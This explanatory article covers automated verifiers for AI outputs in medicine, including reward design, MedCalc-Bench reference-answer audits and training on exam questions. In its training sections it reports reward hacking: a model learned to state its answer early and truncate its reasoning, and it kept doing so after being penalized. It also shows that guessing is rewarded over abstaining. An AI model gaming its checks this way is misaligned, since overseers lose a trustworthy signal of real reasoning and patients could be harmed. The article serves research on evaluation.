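# Automated verifiers for AI outputs in medicine and other high-stakes fields

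## What an automated verifier is and what its pass means

An automated verifier is a program that takes an AI system's output and returns pass, fail or a score, without a person judging that output. Most work on these programs concerns language models (AI systems that produce text, code or tool calls from a text prompt). Most of it has been in mathematics and coding, where a machine can compare an answer with a known result or run the code. Medicine has fewer tasks that a machine can check in these ways, but it does have some, as do a few other fields where a mistake can kill, such as aviation.

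If a prescriber wants 15 mg per kg of a drug for a child who weighs 18 kg, the dose is 270 mg. A program can check a language model's answer by multiplying the same two numbers and comparing the results. It would pass 270 and fail 2,700 without human review.

*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on multiple-choice medical exam questions. A question of this kind asks which drug to give a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning on urination but no fever. The options are five drugs and "none of the above", and the correct answer in the key is nitrofurantoin. A program can check whether the model chose the same letter as the key, but a match only shows that the model agrees with the people who wrote the exam. The best treatment for a real patient depends on her allergies, local antibiotic resistance, and often things nobody wrote down,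 and no formula can take all of that and return one drug.

The letter in the exam key is a reference answer, the stored answer that a verifier compares with an output. A program can also produce reference answers. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a training environment in which a program creates a fictional patient by drawing random values within set ranges, puts the values into a medical formula and stores the result as the reference answer. A model's answer scores 1 if it matches, within 1% for formulas, and 0 otherwise. For a 270 mg dose, the tolerance is 2.7 mg either way, which would make no difference to the child.

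Other verifiers work from a specification, a precise written statement of what a program or output must satisfy, such as "the dose equals weight times 15 mg per kg and never exceeds 1,000 mg". Either kind of verifier can give a false pass, by accepting a wrong or unsafe output, or a false fail, by rejecting a correct and safe one.

### When a pass is enough

A pass is good grounds for trusting a particular output when four conditions hold: the inputs determine a single answer, the inputs are true, the checker does not share the model's errors, and the property it checks is the one that matters to the patient. The child's dose meets the first condition, but it can still fail any of the others even when the multiplication is correct.

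The inputs determine a single answer for the child's dose but not for the pregnant woman's drug. US regulation makes a roughly similar distinction. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that software that supports a clinician's decision can stay outside medical device rules if it offers recommendations, but ordinarily loses that status if it issues one specific treatment directive. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, relaxed this. It does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A verifier needs a stricter standard, because somebody still has to judge that only one option is appropriate, while multiplying 18 by 15 requires no judgment.

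Accurate inputs are hard to guarantee. Suppose a nurse weighs a child at 40 pounds, which is about 18 kg, and types 40 into a field that expects kilograms. The model and the verifier both calculate 600 mg, so the dose passes and the child gets more than twice the intended amount. This cannot happen in the environment that Mao and colleagues built, because the program generates the patient and the record is correct by construction. A good score there is therefore no evidence about records that people typed.

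Shared errors do similar damage. If the verifier gets the child's weight by asking the same language model to read the chart, a misreading goes through both. An out-of-date drug table that feeds both has the same effect. (A bug that only the checker has is less dangerous when the output is a number, since two different mistakes seldom land on the same figure. The usual result is a false fail, which somebody notices.)

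The risk is clearest when the checker is itself a language model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite findings that model judges passed 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers when the answer opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. Language models often write such openings. Checkers that follow fixed rules tend instead to reject correct answers, often because of formatting or an equivalent way of writing the same expression. In one set of mathematics problems, more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct.

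A pass also applies only to the property the verifier checks. The 270 mg dose may be calculated correctly even though the child is allergic to the drug. Likewise, a program may confirm a patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, to the decimal even though the patient should not have the drug.

### Verification and validation

Device regulators have had terms for this last gap for decades. *General Principles of Software Validation*, FDA guidance from 2002, says that software verification provides objective evidence that the product of each development phase meets that phase's specified requirements. Software validation also requires evidence that the specifications themselves conform to users' needs and the device's intended use. Testing is one of several verification activities, along with code inspection and other kinds of analysis.

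The distinction between verification and validation remains, although its legal basis has changed. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* page, the current US rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485 and the definitions in ISO 9000. In the ISO wording reproduced in *Harmony and Me*, by the law firm AGG, verification confirms through objective evidence that a product fulfils its "specified requirements". Electropedia, an online standards vocabulary, defines validation in almost the same way in its *validation* entry (2024), except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". FDA had proposed a separate definition of design validation but dropped it from the final rule, reasoning that the standards' existing terms already covered the idea.

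AI developers use the word "validation" differently, which causes confusion. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA notes that the AI community often uses the word to mean curating data or tuning a model, and asks companies to avoid that usage when they apply to market a device. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming fiscal year.

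In the regulator's sense of the term, an automated verifier does only verification. Even a formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, is still verification. Determining whether the specification was the right one is validation, which people have to do using evidence about patients and how the program is used.

The verifier is also software, so someone has to check it more than once. When the FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it traced 242 to software failures, and 192 of those to defects introduced by changes made after the first release. A hospital makes this kind of change when it updates the dose table its checker uses.

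### Blocking outputs and grading models

Verifiers block bad outputs while a system is in service, grade models in evaluations, and supply the reward in training. When developers grade or train a model, they can prepare the reference answer in advance. Nobody has that answer when the system is in service, so the verifier must calculate it from the patient's data or rely on a specification instead. The same error rates also mean different things in each of these uses.

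Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The checker catches 60 of the unsafe ones and passes 95% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Blocked | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 outputs that pass, 40 (4.5%) are unsafe. Without the checker, 10% would be unsafe, so it cuts the risk by a little more than half, but it also blocks 45 good outputs.

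The 4.5% depends on both the checker and how often the model produces unsafe outputs. If a better model produces only 10 unsafe outputs in 1,000, the same checker passes 4 of them, and about 0.4% of passes are unsafe. If a worse model produces 300, about 15% of passes are unsafe. Interpreting a pass therefore requires the underlying rate of unsafe outputs as well as the catch rate.

Another checker helps only if it catches errors that the existing checks missed. If it catches 60% of the 40 that got through, 16 remain, but if it relies on the same faulty drug table, all 40 could remain.

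The same checker can also be used to grade the model. It passes 89.5% of outputs, close to the 90% that are actually safe, even though 85 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong, because the false passes and false fails happen to nearly cancel. A verifier can therefore be accurate enough to score a model but not nearly accurate enough to decide which of its outputs reach a patient.

### Training, and what the model learns from a pass

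Training with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a verifier rather than from human ratings. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high reward become more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save computing resources. The older method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers as its estimate.

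The procedure starts with one question. The training program samples several answers to it from the current model, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. In *DeepSeekMath* the scorer was itself a trained model. With a verifier, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The program then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

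advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (word or word fragment) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The program adjusts the model to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It limits how much each update can gain from changing those probabilities, and it also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

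Suppose the model gives eight answers to a dosing question and two are correct. Mao and colleagues also sampled eight answers per question, with a related algorithm. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The convention for the standard deviation matters a little, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance would give +1.62 and −0.54.

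If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight pass, and *RePO* (2025) lists this as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard. The model therefore learns only from questions it already gets right some of the time.

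Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions where nearly all answers get the same score, because it enlarges their advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the step for that reason. Dropping it would also reduce the weight on hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

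If all eight answers are wrong but the verifier accepts one, the mean reward is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.331, and the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. That is the largest advantage a pass-or-fail reward can give in a group of eight, so training reinforces a lone false pass on a hard question more strongly than a correct answer to an easier one.

Cai and colleagues worked out how much checker error is tolerable in training. On average, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus the false-fail rate, and a wrong answer receives a reward equal to the false-pass rate. With the checker from the table, those averages are 0.95 and 0.40. The gap of 0.55 is smaller than a perfect checker's gap of 1, but it still favours correct answers. The team also derived corrections for the bias, which improved results on mathematics problems.

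The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors occur at random, regardless of what the answer contains. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often depend on content. Their corrections still worked in tests with such errors, but I would not rely on the average when the model can learn the pattern of errors.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It requires no intent by the model, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

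Zhang and colleagues trained a model on exam questions with a verifier that gave 1 for the right letter in the right format, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for a broken format. The verifier did not assess the reasoning. Partway through training, the model began to open its reasoning section with the answer and cut the reasoning short. When the team penalized this, the model still gave the answer early, in different words. Outputs with the right letter still met the verifier's specification, but the medical reasoning the researchers hoped to train had shrunk to a line or two justifying an answer already given.

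## Clinical calculators: risk scores and kidney-adjusted doses

Clinical calculators turn patient data into a number that guides treatment, such as an estimate of kidney function or a score for stroke risk. The formulas are public and a program can apply them instantly, so calculators seem to be the easiest part of medicine to check automatically. Several teams have used such checks to train language models, but two audits have since found that many of the reference answers in these checks were wrong.

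*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, sorts calculators into two groups. Equation-based calculators put values such as age and weight into a formula. Rule-based calculators add up points for the criteria a patient meets.

The LACE score uses fixed rules to estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after discharge. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 72-year-old man with heart failure. He stayed four days (4 points), was admitted as an emergency (3), has other illnesses worth 2 points, and had visited the emergency department twice in the past few months (2), for a total of 11. Adding the points is easy, and most of the work is reading the record and deciding what counts.

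### How MedCalc-Bench makes and checks its answers

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. It covers 55 calculators listed as most popular on MDCalc, a website many US doctors use. Each case pairs a patient note from a published case report with a question, such as what the patient's HAS-BLED score (a measure of bleeding risk) is. The original release has 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases.

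Doctors would have had to read 11,100 notes to produce the reference answers by hand. Ye and colleagues describe how the team gave most of that work to language models instead. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, and GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed from each note. The researchers wrote a Python script for each calculator to compute the reference answer from those values. They also reviewed the test cases manually.

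A model's answer to an equation-based question passes if it is within 5% of the reference answer, but a rule-based score must match exactly. An answer of 10 for the man with heart failure would therefore fail, even though hospitals commonly treat any LACE score of 10 or more as high risk.

### What a 5% tolerance lets through

The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates creatinine clearance, which prescribers use to adjust the doses of many drugs:

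clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight × sex factor / (72 × creatinine)

Weight is in kilograms, creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood) is in mg/dL, and the sex factor is 0.85 for women and 1 for men. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.25, the result is 60 × 60 × 0.85 / 90, or 34.0 mL/min.

Any answer from 32.3 to 35.7 passes under the 5% tolerance. Prescribers commonly withhold zoledronic acid, an infusion for osteoporosis, when clearance is below 35 (the current label is the authority on the exact cutoff). An answer of 35.5 would pass, but it would wrongly place this woman above that cutoff.

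The same can happen with any patient whose correct clearance is between 33.3 and 36.8, because the tolerance then includes 35. A tighter tolerance would narrow that range but not eliminate it. A checker could also require the answer to fall on the right side of the cut-off, but someone would then have to specify the drug, and MedCalc-Bench questions require only the number.

One argument for the 5% margin is that measurements vary too. If the laboratory had reported this woman's creatinine as 1.20, her clearance would be 35.4 instead of 34.0. Checking the arithmetic cannot remove that uncertainty, but arithmetic errors are easy to avoid, because the program that computes the reference answer could give it directly to the prescriber.

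The Cockcroft-Gault equation gives a single answer only once someone has chosen which body weight to use, and that choice can matter more than the tolerance. MedCalc-Bench's questions on the equation specify actual weight for an underweight patient, the lower of actual and ideal weight for a patient of normal weight, and an adjusted weight for anyone heavier. If the woman is 173 cm tall, her ideal weight is about 64 kg, so the rule keeps her actual 60 kg and the answer is 34.0. If she is 160 cm tall, her ideal weight is about 52.4 kg, so the reference answer drops to 29.7 and 34.0 fails.

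The timing of a measurement can matter even more. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient clinic and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The emergency value is the right one for the question and gives a clearance of 30.3. One model used the clinic value, which doubles the result to 60.6, an error large enough for the check to catch easily.

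### Training against the check

Ye and colleagues list results on the original release, including one for EHRMind, a method for training models on health-record tasks. Its developers trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, and then with verifiable rewards. The model reached 52.0%. Another team reached 57.6% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

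Mao and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, in MedCalc-Env, their environment of computer-generated patients. They report the best results at the time on both MedCalc-Bench and their own test, MedCalc-Eval, which covers more than 700 tasks.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-R1*, looked more closely at the reward. They fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on the original release and then trained them with GRPO, sampling five answers per question. Accuracy on the original test set rose at both stages:

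| Model size | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4.82% | 33.68% | 42.36% |
| 3 billion parameters | 12.49% | 40.65% | 51.34% |

The reward had three parts. One was for the right format. For the second, a larger language model judged whether the formula was valid, which earned 1 point or cost 1. The third was for the number itself: 2 points inside the tolerance or −3 outside it, plus a bonus that shrinks with distance from the reference answer:

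bonus = e^(−|answer − reference answer|)

For the woman whose clearance is 34.0, an exact answer earns 2 + 1 = 3 points for the number. An answer of 35.5 earns 2.22, and 36.0, just outside the tolerance, earns −2.86. Wang and colleagues call the tolerance a clinical safety interval, but the limits in their Cockcroft-Gault example are just 5% either side of the reference answer. The reward doesn't depend on a drug's cut-off, so 35.5 still earns about three-quarters of the full amount.

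They added the bonus because a fixed tolerance works poorly in training. They tried five tolerances, from 0.001 to 10 either side of the reference answer, on questions with decimal answers. Accuracy was between 22.5% and 26.3% with these tolerances and 37.9% with the bonus. If the tolerance is very tight, almost every answer fails and the model has little to learn from, while a very loose tolerance rewards rough guesses as much as exact answers.

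The formula judge, a language model rather than a fixed rule, also helped. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.85%. Without either the judge or the new scoring of the number, it scored 39.60%, slightly less than after fine-tuning alone, which suggests that plain pass-or-fail rewards added little. A judge with 14 billion parameters gave better results than one with 32 billion. Wang and colleagues think the larger judge was too strict and gave the model too few rewards.

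The model seems to have learned most of the new formulas during fine-tuning and how to apply them during training with rewards. The team used GPT-4o to grade whether each answer had the right formula. The share that did was 12.0% before training, 53.9% after fine-tuning and 57.9% after training with rewards. Overall accuracy rose by almost 11 points in that last stage, compared with 4 points for formula recall.

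The gains were uneven. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 87.5% on dosage conversions, though the test set has only 40 of those, from two calculators. It fell from 16.25% before any training to 8.75% on severity scores. Little of the improvement carried over to a different set of 100 medical calculation questions, where the full training raised its score from 24% to 27%.

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, scored 73.95% in the same comparison. (Krohn-Grimberghe mistakenly lists that figure as a result of MedCalc-R1 training.) The EHRMind team had measured 48.1% for DeepSeek-R1 on the original release, so scores from different teams are hard to compare even on a single version.

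### Writing code or looking up the formula

Training a language model to do arithmetic that a computer already does perfectly is odd. One common equation for kidney function multiplies by 0.9938 raised to the power of the patient's age. In an example from Krohn-Grimberghe, a model calculated this factor as 0.7246 for a 53-year-old, but the correct value is 0.7192. One error that small is within the 5% tolerance, but several together can push an answer outside it.

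*Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (Ming, Zhang and Wu, 2026) presents MedCode, a method that trains a model to write a short Python script containing the formula and the patient's values. An ordinary interpreter then runs the script and does the arithmetic. Ming, Zhang and Wu also trained the same models to answer directly. On the original release, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 33.37% with direct answers and 54.39% with code. Mistral-7B scored 37.34% with direct answers and 57.92% with code.

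Code helped least when the hard part was reading the note. With code, Mistral-7B correctly answered 99.59% of the questions on physical measurements but only 18.75% of those on severity scores. Further training on pairs of correct and faulty scripts added 0.95 points for Llama and 1.81 for Mistral. Ming and colleagues sorted the errors by hand and found that this training had reduced small mistakes, such as a wrong coefficient, from 360 to 312. But large ones, such as missing steps or scripts that would not run, rose from 87 to 144.

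One example in the paper pairs a note about a 73-year-old white man with a script that uses an age of 49 and the coefficient for a Black patient. This may only be an editing mistake, but a code interpreter would still run such a script.

Krohn-Grimberghe tried the simpler approach of putting the calculator's formula and scoring rules in the prompt. Doctors do not memorize the formula for APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, so it makes little sense to test whether a model has. On MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later release with different test cases, adding the formula and rules raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, from 51.9% to 81.5% without additional training. A newer model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases. Both models had access to Python. GLM-4.6V may have used it even without the formula, which would explain its much higher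 starting score.

When also given some extra instructions, GLM-4.6V still got 198 of 1,100 cases wrong. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model with search and other tools, solved 140 of those. Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed the remaining 58 and attributed 29 to model errors and 19 to faulty reference answers or grading, but found 10 too ambiguous to classify. If GPT-5.2 Thinking could also solve every case GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be between 94.7% and 97.4%. Most of the benchmark's difficulty apparently came from remembering formulas and doing arithmetic.

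### Right numbers from wrong steps

A correct final number can hide an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues show their trained model's answer for a 59-year-old woman who weighs 44 kg and is 154.2 cm tall. The model calculated her body mass index as 18.7 instead of 18.5, which is at the boundary between underweight and normal. The error didn't affect the result because the benchmark's rule uses 44 kg as her weight in either category. The final clearance of 10.0 was correct and passed.

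Another team graded such steps across the benchmark. According to Ye and colleagues, the team recommended removing 10.3% of the original test cases after a clinician's review, and had a language model grade each step of an answer as well as the result. Krohn-Grimberghe reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under the stricter grading. If every answer that passed this grading had also passed the ordinary check, about three in ten of the answers that the ordinary check accepted contained a faulty step. Some of the grades may be wrong, since a language model gave them.

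### Wrong reference answers

All these scores depend on the reference answers. Ye and colleagues audited the original release and estimate, in the April 2026 version of their paper, that at least 27% of its test answers are likely wrong or impossible to compute.

One note describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes and severely acidic blood. The question asks for his anion gap, which helps explain why blood is acidic, corrected for the blood protein albumin. The note doesn't give his albumin, so GPT-4 had used his haemoglobin value, 17.1 g/dL, which is higher than any living person's albumin. The script did the arithmetic correctly with that value and produced a reference answer of −2.75. Without the correction, his anion gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which fits how ill he was.

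In other cases the error was in the script: the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one value twice. Some questions also made no sense for the patient. One asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar and has a stored answer of 139.392, but the woman's blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL.

The audit had three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, reviewed each of the 1,047 reference answers five times, along with the extracted values and scoring rule used to produce it. It rejected 279 answers (26.6%) in at least four of the five reviews. A physician checked seven of these and agreed with all seven rejections.

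In the second stage, separate runs of the same model calculated every answer from scratch. They had the note, the question, web search and Python, but not the original answer. The runs' answers agreed closely enough to settle 887 cases. In 220 of those, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the new result was that the question had no answer. Together these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

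The two percentages are close, but this is weak confirmation because the same model produced both and may misread a scoring rule the same way every time. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't catch such repeated errors. In the third stage, three physicians worked out answers to 50 of the disputed cases, mostly without seeing either existing answer. Their answers matched the recomputed answers in 37 cases (74%) and the original answers in 10 (20%). For scores below 20, a difference of one point counted as a match.

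These 50 cases came from the 286 suspect ones, so the 20% does not describe the rest of the test set, but it does allow a rough check on the 27%. If the original answer were right in a fifth of all 286, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The real figure could be lower because the team picked cases with large disagreements for the physicians. It could also be higher because the count leaves out 160 cases where the runs' answers did not agree. The physicians' answers may also contain mistakes, since only one physician answered each case.

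Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Many notes cover weeks or months of illness, and the question doesn't specify a date. Official rules also change. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current factor is 4.7. A patient taking 70 mg of methadone a day is therefore on the equivalent of 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Some states still follow the older rule.

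Wrong reference answers make models look less accurate than they are. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models, which scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

### What a model learns from wrong answers

To see how wrong reference answers affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 cases. They kept the prompts, settings and question order identical and changed only the reference answers. One copy was rewarded for matching the original answers, and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

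Both copies started at 28% on the 50 cases that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained with the original answers averaged 38.4% and the one trained with the recomputed answers averaged 51.9%, a gap of 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6), or about seven of the 50 cases. The interval seems to reflect variation between checkpoints (saved stages of the same training run) more than how the gap might change with other patients.

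As expected, the gap was largest on these cases, because the two sets of answers disagreed on them. On all 887 settled test cases, it was 8.7 points (71.4% against 62.6%). That comparison favours the recomputed answers, since the same process produced the answers used for grading. The fairest test of general skill is probably the one on three other question sets: a medical exam and two later releases of MedCalc-Bench. The advantage there was only about one point, but it appeared on all three.

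Even the copy trained with the original answers improved by 10 points. One likely reason is that a model learns very little from isolated mistakes in those answers. It will hardly ever produce −2.75 for an anion gap, so all its attempts at that question are marked wrong, and under GRPO a question has no effect on training when every attempt fails. A mistake that follows a rule does more damage because the model can learn the rule and be rewarded for it repeatedly.

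### A misspelled word and a missing liver

Krohn-Grimberghe found mistakes of this kind in a review that checked all 55 calculators against their clinical sources and turned up more than 20 errors. The published tally lists nine errors in formulas or logic, five programming bugs, three misplaced thresholds and three errors in rounding or precision.

One was a spelling mistake in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic illnesses to estimate a patient's chance of survival. The script looks up each illness in the patient's data by name, but the name for liver disease was misspelled as "liver_diease". Nothing in the data matched, so the script added 0 points. It did not stop with an error because it treats a missing entry as meaning the patient doesn't have the illness.

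The reference score was therefore too low for every patient with liver disease. In the usual version of the index, mild liver disease adds 1 point, and moderate or severe disease adds 3. A patient with severe disease whose score should be 7 would have a reference answer of 4. Training on such cases would reward a model for ignoring liver disease, because the correct answer would be marked wrong.

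A mismatch between two names also kept the points for chronic illness out of APACHE II scores. In the morphine conversion, the factor for fentanyl patches was 0.13 instead of 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour should count as 60 mg of morphine a day, but the script counted it as 3.25 mg.

A few of the corrections are matters of choice. One replaces a liver disease score, MELD-Na, with its successor, MELD 3.0, but the older formula is still correct when someone asks for MELD-Na. One researcher did the audit and used language models to help review the code, but errors such as a misspelled key or a factor that is 18 times too small are easy to confirm.

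### When no answer is the right answer

The correct response to the question about the man with acidic blood is that the note does not give his albumin. That response always fails in the original benchmark, because every reference answer is a number or a date.

A model trained on such a check learns to guess, because refusing to answer always scores 0 and a guess sometimes scores 1. Ye and colleagues therefore keep these cases and change the reference answer to "unknown". Let q be the probability that the note lacks a value the model needs, and p the probability that the model gets the number right when nothing is missing. Answering "unknown" then scores q on average, and giving a number scores (1 − q) × p. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.8, the averages are 0.6 and 0.32, so the model does better to abstain.

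A model that always answered "unknown" would score only 7.4%, because that is the reference answer in 66 of the 887 settled test cases. The scoring scheme treats a wrong number and an unnecessary "unknown" as equally bad, but in a hospital the wrong number is usually worse, since an "unknown" prompts someone to recheck the chart.

### Later versions and the newest scores

The MedCalc-Bench team began publishing corrections in November 2025, with versions 1.1 and 1.2. In December they started a separate release, MedCalc-Bench Verified, to replace version 1.2. The release notes mention fixes to calculator bugs and replacements for patient notes that did not suit their question. Ye and colleagues found the release notes too general to show how the reference answers had changed, and they found no explanation of how the team had verified the new release. They estimate that version 1.2 replaced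 about 70% of the original test cases and answers. The newer test sets have 1,100 cases, 20 for each calculator.

The version makes a large difference to the score. When Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench results for its Claude models in January 2026, it did not state which version it had used. Ye and colleagues ran two of the models on both:

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Original release | Version 1.2 |
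|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic probably used the original release, because its figures are closer to the results on that version. Verified also has faults. Ten of the 19 faulty cases that Krohn-Grimberghe found among the hardest questions came from the APACHE II mismatch.

The newest results, from October 2026, are on version 1.0.7 of Verified. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached 86.73% in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* by splitting the work between two models. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each calculator, wrote a program for it, tested the program on eight training cases and repaired it if necessary. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only extracted the values from each note. A fine-tuned model from the same family scored 69.46% on its own.

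Zhong and colleagues also cite an average score of 86.24% over five runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python. The difference is about five cases in 1,100, and they do not claim that it is statistically significant.

Their system got 146 cases wrong, 80 because it misread the note and 66 because of errors in the generated program. In one note, a man was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The reference answer counts that as high cholesterol, but the model did not, so it scored his risk of a heart attack or similar event as 4 instead of 5.

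In another case, the program had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found a match inside the longer word and used the conversion for cortisone. The check caught the error because the result was 4.89 mg and the reference answer is 6.029 mg.

The reference answer is also slightly off. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone corresponds to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a factor of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. The stored answer of 6.029 mg results from truncating the factor to 0.037 before multiplying. Krohn-Grimberghe had already listed rounding partway through this conversion as an error. The 5% tolerance is useful here because a model that answers 6.11 mg still passes.

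## Medical exam questions and answers graded by another model

Most medical questions can't be answered with a formula, so a script cannot compute the answer as it can for creatinine clearance. Exam questions can be used instead because they come with an answer key. Some researchers trained models to choose the correct option. Others removed the options and used a second language model to check whether a written answer matched the key, or used models to grade the reasoning or the whole reply. Papers use the word "verifiable" for all of these, even when the only check is a grade from another model.

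### Rewarding the right letter

In MED-RLVR, Zhang and colleagues used the strictest check, which rewards only the right letter in the right format. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The training data included no examples of medical reasoning.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same questions and answers. The two copies did about equally well on 1,273 new MedQA questions. On 818 health questions from another test, MMLU-Pro, the copy trained with rewards scored about 8 points higher. Zhang and colleagues think this copy had learned to reason while the fine-tuned one had learned shortcuts. But the fine-tuned copy could only answer with a letter, so part of the gap may come from the other copy being able to write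 out its reasoning first.

They divide the training run into six stages:

1. The model ignores the required format and gives a short, unstructured answer.
2. It follows the format but is wordy.
3. It becomes concise. When asked which drug to add to aspirin for a man with chest pain, it picks clopidogrel and dismisses each of the other four as "not the best choice for this patient".
4. It opens its reasoning with the answer, the first form of reward hacking in the run.
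5. It reasons step by step, but before the section reserved for reasoning. For a woman with abdominal pain, that section contains only the words "Obstruction of the cystic duct".
6. It moves the reasoning back into the section and keeps it brief, but some answers still show reward hacking.

The researchers had not seen the fourth stage reported in mathematics or coding. They suggest it happens because the prompt lists the options, so the model has only a few answers to choose from. Penalizing wrong letters slightly reduced accuracy and made the hacking more common.

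The chest pain question comes up again in the sixth stage. The model still picks clopidogrel, a standard addition to aspirin, but part of its stated reason is that the man's heart pumps out 58% of its blood with each beat. That figure is normal and is no reason to give the drug. The model loses no reward for the faulty reason, and a random guess on a question with six options would also earn the full reward one time in six.

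### Open questions with one stored answer

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems*, made guessing harder by removing the answer options. They started with 192,000 exam questions and dropped short ones, those that three small models all answered correctly, and those with more than one right answer. GPT-4o then removed ambiguous questions and rewrote the rest as open questions, with the correct option as the reference answer. The team used the remaining questions, about 40,000, to train HuatuoGPT-o1.

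One question describes a 30-year-old woman who has been to India and now has chills, fever, headaches and jaundice, and asks for the most severe complication of her condition. The options were heart block, facial paralysis, cerebral edema (swelling of the brain) and aplastic crisis, and the answer key gave cerebral edema. The exam's writers only had to make that the best of the four, so other answers are defensible when the options are removed. The woman probably has malaria, and a sample response in the paper gives cerebral malaria, which often involves brain swelling. The grader has to decide whether that matches cerebral edema.

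GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference answer and returns true or false. The team checked 200 verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second. A rule that required an exact match was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time, largely because medical conditions often have several names. A fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters reached 94.0% and 91.0%. These figures measure whether the judge can recognize the reference answer when it is worded differently, not whether a physician would accept the answer for the patient.

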